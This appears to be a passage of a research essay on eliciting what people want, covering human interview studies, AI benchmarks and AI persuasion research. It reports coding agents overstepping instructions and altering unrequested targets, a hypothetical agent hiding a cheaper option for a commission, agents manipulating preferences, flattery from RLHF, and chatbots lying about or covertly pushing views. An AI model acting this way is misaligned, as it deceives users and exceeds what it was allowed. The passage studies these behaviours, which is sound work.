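In the most interesting case, a physician wanted a system to help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions. He said the main problem was that they sent too many patients to dermatologists, so the analyst recorded reducing these referrals as the system's goal. When the analyst asked for typical cases, the physician described doctors who prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds,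 the physician said the main goal was for general practitioners to recognise when a condition could be severe, not to reduce visits to dermatologists.

The physician may have cared most about severe conditions from the start and expressed it badly, or he may have settled on that goal during those ten seconds. Asking him for examples was valuable in either case, because it revealed a conflict that asking for his goal had not. A system designed to reduce referrals could discourage some of the referrals that a system for spotting severe disease should encourage.

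Analysts miss many of these opportunities during the conversation. A later study, *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018), found that analysts spotted 32% of the known ambiguities during the interview. The analyst and another reviewer found the other 68% when they went over the interview afterwards, and the ambiguities each of them found were significantly different. A short second interview may therefore be more useful than a longer first one.

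### Changed minds, misunderstandings and changed facts

A stated requirement can change for several reasons. If the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, hears about the 14-hour layover and asks for flight B instead, they have changed their mind. If they say "Washington" and the analyst writes down Seattle, the analyst has misunderstood. If the Monday meeting moves to Wednesday, circumstances have changed, and the original request may have been clear.

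Better questioning can prevent the mistake about Seattle and prompt the change of mind earlier, when it is less disruptive. It can't stop someone from moving the meeting, but an analyst could ask what should happen if they do.

Records of software projects seldom make these distinctions. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), which drew on interviews at 12 companies, identified unstable requirements as a challenge, as several earlier studies had. These findings show that the problem is familiar, but not how many changes the companies could have avoided. The consultant Capers Jones has often estimated that requirements grow by about 2% a month. If that compounds, they grow by 43% in 18 months, but the estimate comes from a consultancy's own data, which outsiders can't easily check.

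Sharon McGee and Des Greer took a more informative approach in 2011 by recording the source of each change in a government software project over 16 months. Changes in the customer's organisation or its vision of the project tended to be expensive but valuable to the customer. Changes that came from the specification or the technical solution were cheaper and easier to control. This was only one project, and it had too few market-driven changes to analyse. Still, some of the most expensive changes were also among the most useful, which is a good reason not to count every change as a failure of elicitation.

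Surveys of failed projects are a poor guide to why projects fail. In the Standish Group's widely quoted 1994 survey, the reason IT managers gave most often for projects running into trouble was incomplete requirements, at 13%. These were opinions, and managers may find it easier to blame a vague client than their own planning. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef showed in 2010 that Standish's success rates depend heavily on the original forecasts, so a company can look successful just by padding its estimates.

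### How a label or a number affects the designer

The way an analyst words a client's wishes can influence what designers do with them. In two experiments, with 42 and 34 participants, Rahul Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues gave people the same list of wishes, labelled as requirements for some and as ideas for others. Those who received "requirements" produced designs that were, on average, less original but more practical.

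Whether this counts as distortion depends on the client's needs. If the analyst records "a short layover" as a requirement, the designer may hide flights with long layovers. If the analyst records it as an idea, the designer might suggest breaking the journey with a night in a hotel, which could be inspired or useless. The finding is plausible and comes from two randomised experiments, but the samples were small and the same team ran both.

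Early numbers can also influence the people building the system. In 2005, Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook asked people to estimate how long the same software project would take. Those who had read a guess of 20 months gave much longer estimates than those who had read a guess of two months. The experiment had only a couple of dozen participants, but the result agrees with the strong evidence for anchoring in other factual estimates. The result is weaker evidence about requirements themselves, because they express wishes, which can't turn out to be right or wrong the way a schedule can.

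Analysts also bring prior knowledge to their questioning. Ferrari and colleagues cite research in which knowledge of the client's field helped analysts understand the client but could also give them tunnel vision, so that they discarded relevant information. They also cite research that found a group generated ideas more effectively when it included someone who knew nothing about the field.

### Asking people to explain themselves

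Requirements engineers constantly ask people why they want something, but a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler gives a reason for caution. They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked from very good to poor. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people seize on reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinions to fit.

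One objection is that experts don't decide what a student should like. Wilson and colleagues partly answered it in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to give reasons first were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. This is better evidence that asking for reasons led people away from their own tastes, but it came from much the same group of researchers, and both experiments were small. An analyst can reasonably conclude that asking for reasons may change a preference, but not that the effect is usually as strong as in the jam experiment.

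People can also give sincere reasons for an opinion they never expressed. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people in Sweden rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of the statements and asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

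This effect, called *choice blindness*, has replicated better than the jam result. The same group had found it in 2005 when people chose between photographs of faces, and other researchers have since reproduced the basic failure to notice a switch. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues reported that false feedback could still affect people's political attitudes a week later.

The risk for an analyst lies in reading requirements back to the client. Ferrari and colleagues recommend summarising what the client has said, and their analyst caught several misunderstandings that way. But a client may agree to a wrong summary without noticing the error, and may even go on to defend it. It would be safer to ask the client what the system should do in a new case and check whether the answer fits the summary.

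Even asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it. In a 1980 experiment on this *question-behaviour effect*, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. When the charity later called, 31% agreed to help, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a prediction.

Later research suggests a much smaller effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A 2015 review of health behaviours by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found only 0.09, and signs that journals had favoured positive results. Asking travellers whether they would use a feature that compares layovers might therefore make them slightly more likely to use it. That could affect a demand forecast, but it is unlikely to ruin an interview.

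### Questions that add information and questions that move the answer

Asking about concrete cases has the most support. The physician's example supports it, and in an experiment with reference librarians, interviews designed to help them recall particular episodes produced broader and more detailed accounts than standard interviews did.

The evidence for prototypes is more mixed. In 1984, Boehm and two colleagues had seven teams build the same small program. The three teams that began with prototypes used about 45% less effort than the four that began with written specifications, and produced programs that were easier to use but somewhat less robust. Expectations for prototypes should be modest, because the study was very small and the 2006 review did not find a benefit from intermediate representations.

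A prototype can also steer requirements. After the summer-camp interviews, the student analysts looked at five existing apps and added 20 statements each. On average, between 28% and 42% of these covered topics that were new to the analyst, but the additions focused more on the app's users than on what the client had originally wanted.

| What the analyst does | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
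|---|---|---|
| Asks about a particular past case | Brings out facts and conflicting goals | Moderate for recall, mostly examples for goals |
| Asks when an assumption would fail, or what would follow from it | Reveals unstated conditions | Suggestive, mostly from questionnaires |
| Shows a rough prototype | Lets the client notice problems, but may narrow the alternatives | Mixed, from small studies |
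| Offers a few options to choose from | Moves the answer towards the options shown | Good for consumer choices, little tested on requirements |
| Demands reasons before the client has decided | Favours whatever is easy to explain | A few small experiments |
| Mentions a number early | Pulls estimates towards it | Strong for factual estimates, weaker for wants |

A question can belong in more than one row. "What would happen if you landed at eleven?" asks about a consequence, but it also suggests that landing at eleven might be a problem. If the traveller replies that the meeting starts at nine, the analyst can check that in the calendar. But the question may have created the concern if the traveller says only that eleven sounds a bit late. The analyst could then ask about the last time the traveller landed at that hour, and wait for the answer before mentioning what an earlier arrival is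 worth.

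## Can AI systems find out, or help form, what a user wants?

AI systems can now interview a client much as a human analyst does, but how much they learn depends on what the client already knows. A shop owner with a refund policy can describe it when asked. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, so asking which width they prefer won't help. Researchers have tested AI systems on both kinds of client, usually played by another AI model.

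### A client who knows all the answers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An AI agent receives an incomplete request for new software and questions a simulated client, played by the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. The client answers only what the agent asks, and if the agent asks for the whole specification, the client tells it to pick a topic. Another copy of Luna checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. For 561 of 4,418 questions, this checker sent back the client's first draft, and just over half of the drafts it sent back were wrong.

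When the agent has finished questioning the client, one copy of it writes the software and a separate copy answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. The copies can't communicate, because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could alert the copy writing the software to a rule it had missed. A job counts as passed only if the software passes every test.

The nine models passed between 39% and 67% of the jobs, with GPT-6 Astra in first place. Models that scored higher on the questions also tended to pass more jobs (the correlation was 0.89). But there were only nine models, and a stronger model would probably be better at both interviewing and programming, so this is weak evidence that good interviews lead to good software. Li and colleagues tested that more directly by varying what two of the weaker models knew:

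| Jobs passed by | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss from the missing requirements. The agents could have asked more questions, since there was no limit. In a typical interview, they stopped after the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They also misunderstood some of what they heard, giving wrong answers 3% to 6% of the time about requirements the client had fully explained.

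Both models did much worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna passed 26% of the jobs and Flash 13%, perhaps because they confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. SWE-Clar's client answers from a written list that never changes, but a human client may see a half-finished program and realise that they want something else. These results therefore aren't a good reason to stop showing clients early versions of their software.

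### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 388 people to compare ways of helping them describe their taste in news articles. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks questions and chooses each one based on the earlier answers. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes, using open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. Others spent up to five minutes writing a prompt that described what they wanted.

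Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the conversation or the prompt.

| Task | New cases | Open-ended questions compared with written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing online articles to read | 16 | Better |
| Deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 | About the same |
| Deciding which strings look like email addresses | 54 | Better |

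GPT-4 gave a probability for each judgment. An 80% chance that someone would want to read an article scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The comparison also rewarded methods that led to good predictions early. After the full five minutes, asking questions still generally led to better predictions, but the difference wasn't always statistically significant, so part of the advantage was speed. The result for email addresses was also weaker when a newer model, GPT-4o, made the predictions.

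Writing a prompt was harder than people realised. Those who wrote prompts describing their taste in articles rated the prompts' coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the articles. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu.

A model can also ask poor questions. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, one person mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten further questions about it. The person asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, for instance in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

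Many participants said that the questions raised points they hadn't considered, so the questions may also have changed what they wanted. To check, the researchers compared how often people approved of each new case after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a prompt, and found no sign of a difference. This is reassuring, but the group averages could stay the same if the questions made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. Writing about stealing bread for five minutes may also have changed the views of people in the comparison group.

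### A reward for making wishes more specific

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DISCOVERLLM* that when people can't answer a question, a model should give them something to react to. They trained two small models to do so. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say which tone they mean. They find a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. After seeing both, they realise they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

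Each of their simulated users is based on an existing story, article or drawing. A language model lists the requirements the work satisfies, makes them gradually vaguer, and arranges them in a tree. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". The simulated user begins with only the vaguest wishes and discovers a more specific one when the model asks about it directly or shows it in a draft. Near misses also help, so a few stories about other pets may eventually lead the user to the cat. Until then, the user can only say something like "maybe another type of pet?"

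During training, the model earns a reward for each reply:

reward = number of newly discovered wishes − penalty for length

The penalty is at most 1. A reply that uncovers both "cat" and "indoors" but runs a little long might earn 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a short reply that uncovers nothing earns 0.

In creative writing, the best of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B uncovered 45% of the wishes, compared with 39% for an untrained version instructed to help users discover what they wanted. These figures exclude wishes that every model or no model uncovered. Training the other model, from the Llama family, didn't help it uncover more wishes in technical writing. Without training or special instructions, Qwen almost always kept revising a single draft, however vague the user's complaints. The best trained version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

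Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models and rate the interaction from 1 to 10. Of those who used a trained model, 84% gave it at least 8, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, which would fit these percentages, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model beat the original by one person. It also did better on average satisfaction with the finished writing and on time spent, but the study is too small to provide strong evidence.

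Some participants said that the trained model "knew my needs" or "anticipated what I was thinking". They may be right, but someone who forms a wish while reading a suggestion could easily feel the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery, not construction. Their simulated user can come to want only what is already in the tree, much as the child in Kivetz and colleagues' example has a disposition towards sweet things before tasting chocolate.

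### Features that need an example or an explanation

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, go further by distinguishing the kinds of help that people need before they can say what they want. They borrow three categories from the economics of how consumers judge products:

| Kind of feature | What the shopper needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price or size |
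| Experience | Examples to look at | A slogan printed on the front |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

To see whether people differ in this way, they asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

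Saracay and colleagues call these preferences "unlocked", but this only means that the person then typed a response. Nobody bought a sweater, and the study didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later. It also had no group that was simply asked the question again, so we can't tell how many would have answered without help. The participants were mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. The study is still good evidence that a clarifying question is often not enough, even for something as ordinary as a sweater. The kind of help needed also varied from person to person, except for gender, which fell into the same category for everyone.

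The researchers then built a benchmark called CoShop, in which AI agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated shoppers. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, does some research and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by then. The pick counts as correct if it matches a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

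Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had all of the shopper's preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out. Part of this drop comes from the five-turn limit. Saracay and colleagues isolated the rest of the drop for GPT-5.2, which scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

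None of the five models tested regularly explained technical features, although their instructions described the three categories. GPT-5.2 instead used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm what they had already said. When one shopper wanted a film with "a strong adult female lead", it asked how strict that requirement was.

The exact scores depend heavily on how the simulated shoppers work. Saracay and colleagues assigned features to the three categories from each customer's past purchases. They counted a feature as a search feature if the customer had chosen it unusually often, and as a credence feature if it was rare in the catalogue. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, so unlike most real readers, they can't say whose books they like until the agent explains.

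The simulated shoppers also take in long descriptions that most people would stop reading well before the end. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46% when full catalogue entries replaced the agents' descriptions of items. Those entries draw on 77 to 102 features, depending on the catalogue, and the simulated shopper learns each feature from a single mention.

### Keeping up with a changing request

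Even when people can say what they want, they may say something different soon afterwards. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested whether models can follow such changes. They turned standard problems in mathematics, database queries, web search and programming into conversations. The user might add a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (from New York to Brooklyn), or move to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

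GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of the mathematics problems when it got each one in a single message, but only 80.5% after six such changes. Switching to another task caused most of the decline. GPT-5.5 still solved 97.0% after revisions to two details alone, compared with 87.5% after two switches of task. In programming, the least affected models declined less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, for example, fell only from 86% to 84%. Three other models' scores fell to zero, in at least one case because the model used up its allowance of tool calls.

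Losing track of the request explains only part of the drop. On database queries where the task changed, repeating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The model scored 80% when the whole problem came in one message, so the earlier parts of the conversation still seem to have lowered its accuracy.

### A target set before the conversation

Tack and colleagues built each conversation backwards. They started from the original problem and invented earlier requests that could have led to it, so every conversation ends at a question with a known answer. The other benchmarks also need a right answer to score against:

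| Benchmark | Who answers the agent | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | A language model | Requirements taken from a real job |
| DiscoverLLM | A language model | An existing story, article or drawing |
| CoShop | A language model | An item that a real customer bought or rated highly |
| Evolving intent | Mostly scripted messages | The original problem |
| GATE | A person | The person's own judgments after the conversation |

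In every row but the last, the right answer exists before the conversation starts. The simulated user may be unaware of it at first, as in DiscoverLLM and CoShop, but can't end up wanting anything else. So even the benchmarks designed around how preferences form measure how well an agent recovers a preset answer.

This matters for the booking agent, whose opening figure of $10 or $100 could set an undecided traveller's *w*. A simulated traveller with a hidden *w* of $60 would give the same answer either way:

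| Figure in the question | Simulated traveller | Real traveller |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Says $60, gets flight B | Says $25, gets flight A |
| $100 | Says $60, gets flight B | Says $65, gets flight B |

A benchmark that uses the simulated traveller would give the agent full marks in both cases. Nothing the agent says can change the simulated traveller's *w*, so the benchmark couldn't detect that the opening figure determines which ticket the real traveller gets.

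A fixed target is reasonable for many tasks. In SWE-Clar, the client has a refund rule, and the finished program either follows it or doesn't. Even in such tasks, some of the real clients may have changed their minds. When Li, Wang and colleagues traced how requirements had emerged in the original conversations, they used the client's final version of any that had changed. This makes the tests repeatable, but it leaves out the difficult part of a freelancer's job that involves handling those changes.

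Kim and colleagues and Saracay and colleagues both point out that their simulated users never forget or abandon a preference, which makes them easier to help than real people. Agents that do badly with these users would presumably do worse with people who change their minds. But other rules make the benchmarks harder than real life. CoShop, for example, counts every sweater but one as a failure, while a real shopper might be happy with any of several. The scores could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of how well these agents would serve people.

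These benchmarks are better at showing specific weaknesses than at showing which agent would be better to use. An agent that stops asking questions after hearing half the requirements, or never explains an unfamiliar fabric, has a fault that would probably matter to real users too. But an agent could do well on CoShop by reciting the whole catalogue, which would annoy nearly everyone.

GATE avoids the fixed target by letting people judge the new cases for themselves. But its score measures how well a model predicts what people say after the conversation, so the score would also go up if the questions pushed people towards simpler and more predictable views. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing invented characters, they got a similar ranking of the methods for articles and email addresses, but not for stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore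 be a poor substitute for people on moral questions, where people's views are often hard to put into words.

### What tests with real users could add

An experimenter could learn much more by giving people what they chose. Suppose 400 people are randomly assigned to talk to one of two shopping agents, and each receives the sweater they pick. One agent explains fabrics before prices, and the other explains prices first. A third group of 200 gets the same information on a printed page. After a month, everyone says whether they would choose the same sweater again, and can exchange it for free.

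If 60% of the first agent's users choose wool and 30% of the second's do, the order of the conversation has affected what people buy, but that alone doesn't show which agent served them better. If 25% of the first group exchange their sweaters and 10% of the second do, the second agent probably served its users better. Comparing these results with those for the printed page would show whether the conversation added anything beyond the facts. A low exchange rate would be imperfect evidence, since people can get used to a sweater they would never have picked on their own.

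Studies of this kind cost more than simulations, mostly because of the sweaters and the month of waiting. The conversations would cost less. Kim and colleagues paid each of their 75 participants £3 for about 15 minutes, and at that rate 1,000 people would cost £3,000. Simulated users make sense for training a model and catching obvious faults, but a developer who claims that an agent helps people work out what they want should also test it on people.

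### When to ask and when to guess

An agent that never asks questions may do serious damage, but asking about everything tires the user. The value-of-a-question calculation implies that an agent should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that coding agents mostly don't do this. They wrote instructions for 69 kinds of routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a code project. They varied how clearly each instruction specified the action and its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or one that other people relied on. The agents could act without anyone confirming each step.

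When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were safe. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 9% were safe, and in 75% the agent changed something it shouldn't have touched. Agents acted almost as often when more damage was possible, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones.

The agents overstepped their instructions in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and software. Including the runs in which they did nothing, the share was 27% to 46%. None of the models is among today's strongest, and many of the instructions were vague on purpose, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents overstep their instructions at work.

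Among the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. The software around the model also mattered. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex program, but in only 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex may give the model an easier way to ask. If so, developers could get existing models to ask more questions with fairly little effort.

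Suppose a question takes $2 of an engineer's time, and restoring a wrongly deleted branch costs $100. If the agent has a 75% chance of deleting the wrong branch, guessing costs $75 on average, so it should ask. If one command restores the branch and the whole repair costs $2, guessing costs $1.50 on average, so it should guess. The dollar amounts are invented, but whether to ask often depends on how easily someone can undo the mistake.

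In creative work, a wrong guess may be useful. The overly emotional essay took a minute or two to read and helped its reader see what they wanted, which asking about tone had failed to do. An agent writing a poem can therefore guess early and show the result, while one about to delete a company's database should ask which one the company means.

Answering questions takes time and patience. CoShop limits each conversation to 20 questions, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people will tolerate. But people in GATE's study generally found its interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. Most of the benefit came early, so a short interview may be enough.

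People may also stop reading what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but someone who has approved thirty in a row is likely to approve the next without much thought. An agent should therefore save its questions for decisions that matter. For the flight to Washington, it could send one message before buying that lists the fare, layover and arrival time of each flight. The traveller would then have examples to compare and would see that flight A lands after the meeting starts.

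## Which version of a goal should count when conversation changes it?

When the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, they value an hour of waiting at $20. Ten minutes later, after talking to the agent, they value it at $60. Flight A is the better buy by $260 at the first value, but flight B is better by $220 at the second. The agent can buy only one of them, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

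The traveller now wants ticket B, which is a reason to buy it. But the agent took part in the ten-minute conversation that changed the traveller's mind, so whether B is the right ticket depends partly on what happened in it.

### Three conversations that end at $60

Suppose the agent looks up the layover airport and tells the traveller that the lounge closes at ten, so they would spend the night on a metal bench. The traveller had expected a sofa. They would pay about $20 to avoid an hour on a sofa, but $60 to avoid an hour on a bench.

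In a different conversation, the traveller already knows about the bench. The agent still describes the armrests that stop anyone lying down, the security announcement every ten minutes and the floor polisher that comes round at four. The traveller could have worked all this out, but now they can picture the night, and *w* rises to $60.

In a third conversation, an airline pays the company behind the agent a commission on flight B. The agent mentions the bench and the floor polisher but leaves out a hotel across the road with rooms for $60. A room would take eight hours off the wait. Even at the new *w*, flight A with a room would cost 900 + 60 + 6 × 60 = $1,320, $200 less than B.

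All three travellers say "$60", ask for flight B and may well thank the agent. Their final preferences are identical, so a system that uses only those can't distinguish the conversations. A transcript would help, but it wouldn't mention the hotel or the commission.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The closed lounge is a reason in this sense, and hiding the hotel is deceptive. The detail about the floor polisher is harder to classify. It is true and the traveller can check it, but it may have changed *w* because it was easy to imagine rather than because it mattered much.

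The traveller may have wanted to sleep all along, and *w* may have risen only because the closed lounge showed them how little sleep flight A would allow. If so, the agent corrected a belief without changing what the traveller fundamentally wants. That makes buying B easier to justify, but it doesn't give the agent a general test, because the commissioned agent also changed the traveller's beliefs.

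### A model in which the AI can change what people want

AI researchers usually model a decision-maker with a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed function with a family of functions, written R_θ. The symbol θ stands for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. An action *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and the person:

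(*s*, θ) becomes (*s*′, θ′) with probability T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

In the flight example, θ is *w*, and the agent's remarks about the bench move it from 20 to 60, so the same purchase has two scores, one for each value. If the same plan were best under every θ the person could reach, the agent could follow that plan. When no plan is best under all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous", because someone has to decide which θ counts.

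In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each later exposure at +100. The total is +100 after three exposures and keeps growing with each one, so a system that adds up the scores as they come in will convert him.

Most people would say the later Bob's scores shouldn't count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that people welcome, so we can't identify the bad kind from the mathematics alone. For example, the model represents each of the three conversations about the bench as a move from 20 to 60.

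Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. The table gives the total costs under the traveller's two values of *w*, including those for a new flight C, which costs $950 and has a 10-hour layover.

| Flight | Cost at *w* = $20 | Cost at *w* = $60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,180 | $1,740 |
| B | $1,440 | $1,520 |
| C | $1,150 | $1,550 |

#### Initial preferences

If we leave flight C aside for now, an agent that goes by the traveller's original $20 buys A. This protects the traveller from sales pitches, but the agent could also tell them about the closed lounge, hear them ask for B and still buy A. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

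Serving someone's original preferences can also leave that person worse off. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he wanted to stop.

#### Final preferences

An agent that judges flights by the traveller's final *w* buys B once *w* has reached $60. But an agent that plans ahead would try to stop *w* from reaching $60. The best flight costs the traveller $1,520 when *w* is $60 and only $1,180 when it is $20, so the agent scores better if it never mentions the lounge. It would score better still by persuading the traveller that airports are peaceful at night, because flight A would cost only $900 if *w* fell to zero.

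Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this approach, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The comparison is loose, since the rater is usually not the person the model later serves, but it is consistent with trained models' tendency to flatter.

#### Current preferences

The agent could instead judge each moment by the preferences the traveller has at that moment, so the traveller on the bench decides how bad the bench is. Suppose *w* would be $60 during the night, but the agent could lower it to $20 with a stream of soothing messages, which the traveller would pay $100 to avoid. With the messages, flight A costs 900 + 100 + 14 × 20 = $1,280, compared with $1,520 for B, so the agent buys A and sends the messages.

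Some travellers would be grateful for a calmer night. Others would object that they had asked for a flight, not treatment. The calculation is the same as in Bob's case, where later benefits outweigh an unpleasant start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks work this way, since each click reflects the user's state at the time.

A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives, because an agent that optimizes only its next reply has no reason to influence the traveller's mood tomorrow. But it may still announce "a fantastic fare!" and leave out the layover, much as a recommender with a short horizon chooses clickbait.

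#### Limits on influence

Another approach forbids the agent from changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Under a strict ban, the agent couldn't mention the closed lounge if that would raise *w*, so the traveller wouldn't learn of the closure until ten o'clock that night.

A milder rule is to judge the purchase by the preferences the traveller would have developed without the AI. This gives B if they would have read about the lounge elsewhere, and A if they would never have heard of it, no matter how useful the information would have been.

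Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if every version of the person would consider the overall result at least as good as having no AI. If the traveller would book A without the agent, the agent can't buy B, because the traveller at $20 would be $260 worse off. It can buy C, which beats A at both values of *w*. C is a sensible compromise, even though the traveller would now slightly prefer B.

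Without a flight like C, the agent can only book A. The rule also excludes an option if any preference the person *could* reach counts against it. If the agent could persuade the traveller to lower *w* to zero, it can't book C, because a traveller whose *w* is zero would object to paying $50 more than A costs. So the agent may do less for people who are easier to influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that no straightforward solution may exist.

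They also note that their model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences. This seems a serious limitation in the flight example. If the third traveller learned about the commission, they would probably complain about how the agent had changed their mind, whatever they thought of flight B.

### How far can a conversation move people?

The more an AI system can change what people want, the more these problems matter. Most of the good evidence concerns political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. These debaters had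 chosen the topics and spent three weeks preparing.

The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its influence also extends beyond survey answers. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

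People can find a conversation informative even when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the effect. The experiment was about beliefs rather than goals, but it suggests that an agent can't show its influence was legitimate by asking the traveller, "Did you learn something useful?"

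Covert persuasion in everyday use appears to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

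| | Change on a three-question scale | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The researchers calculated the percentages after seeing the data by treating one survey item as a hypothetical vote. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may well be zero. The result on the full scale only just reached statistical significance.

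The main obstacle to covert persuasion was lack of opportunity. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it. But people whose earlier conversations had offered more opportunities weren't persuaded any more than the rest, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

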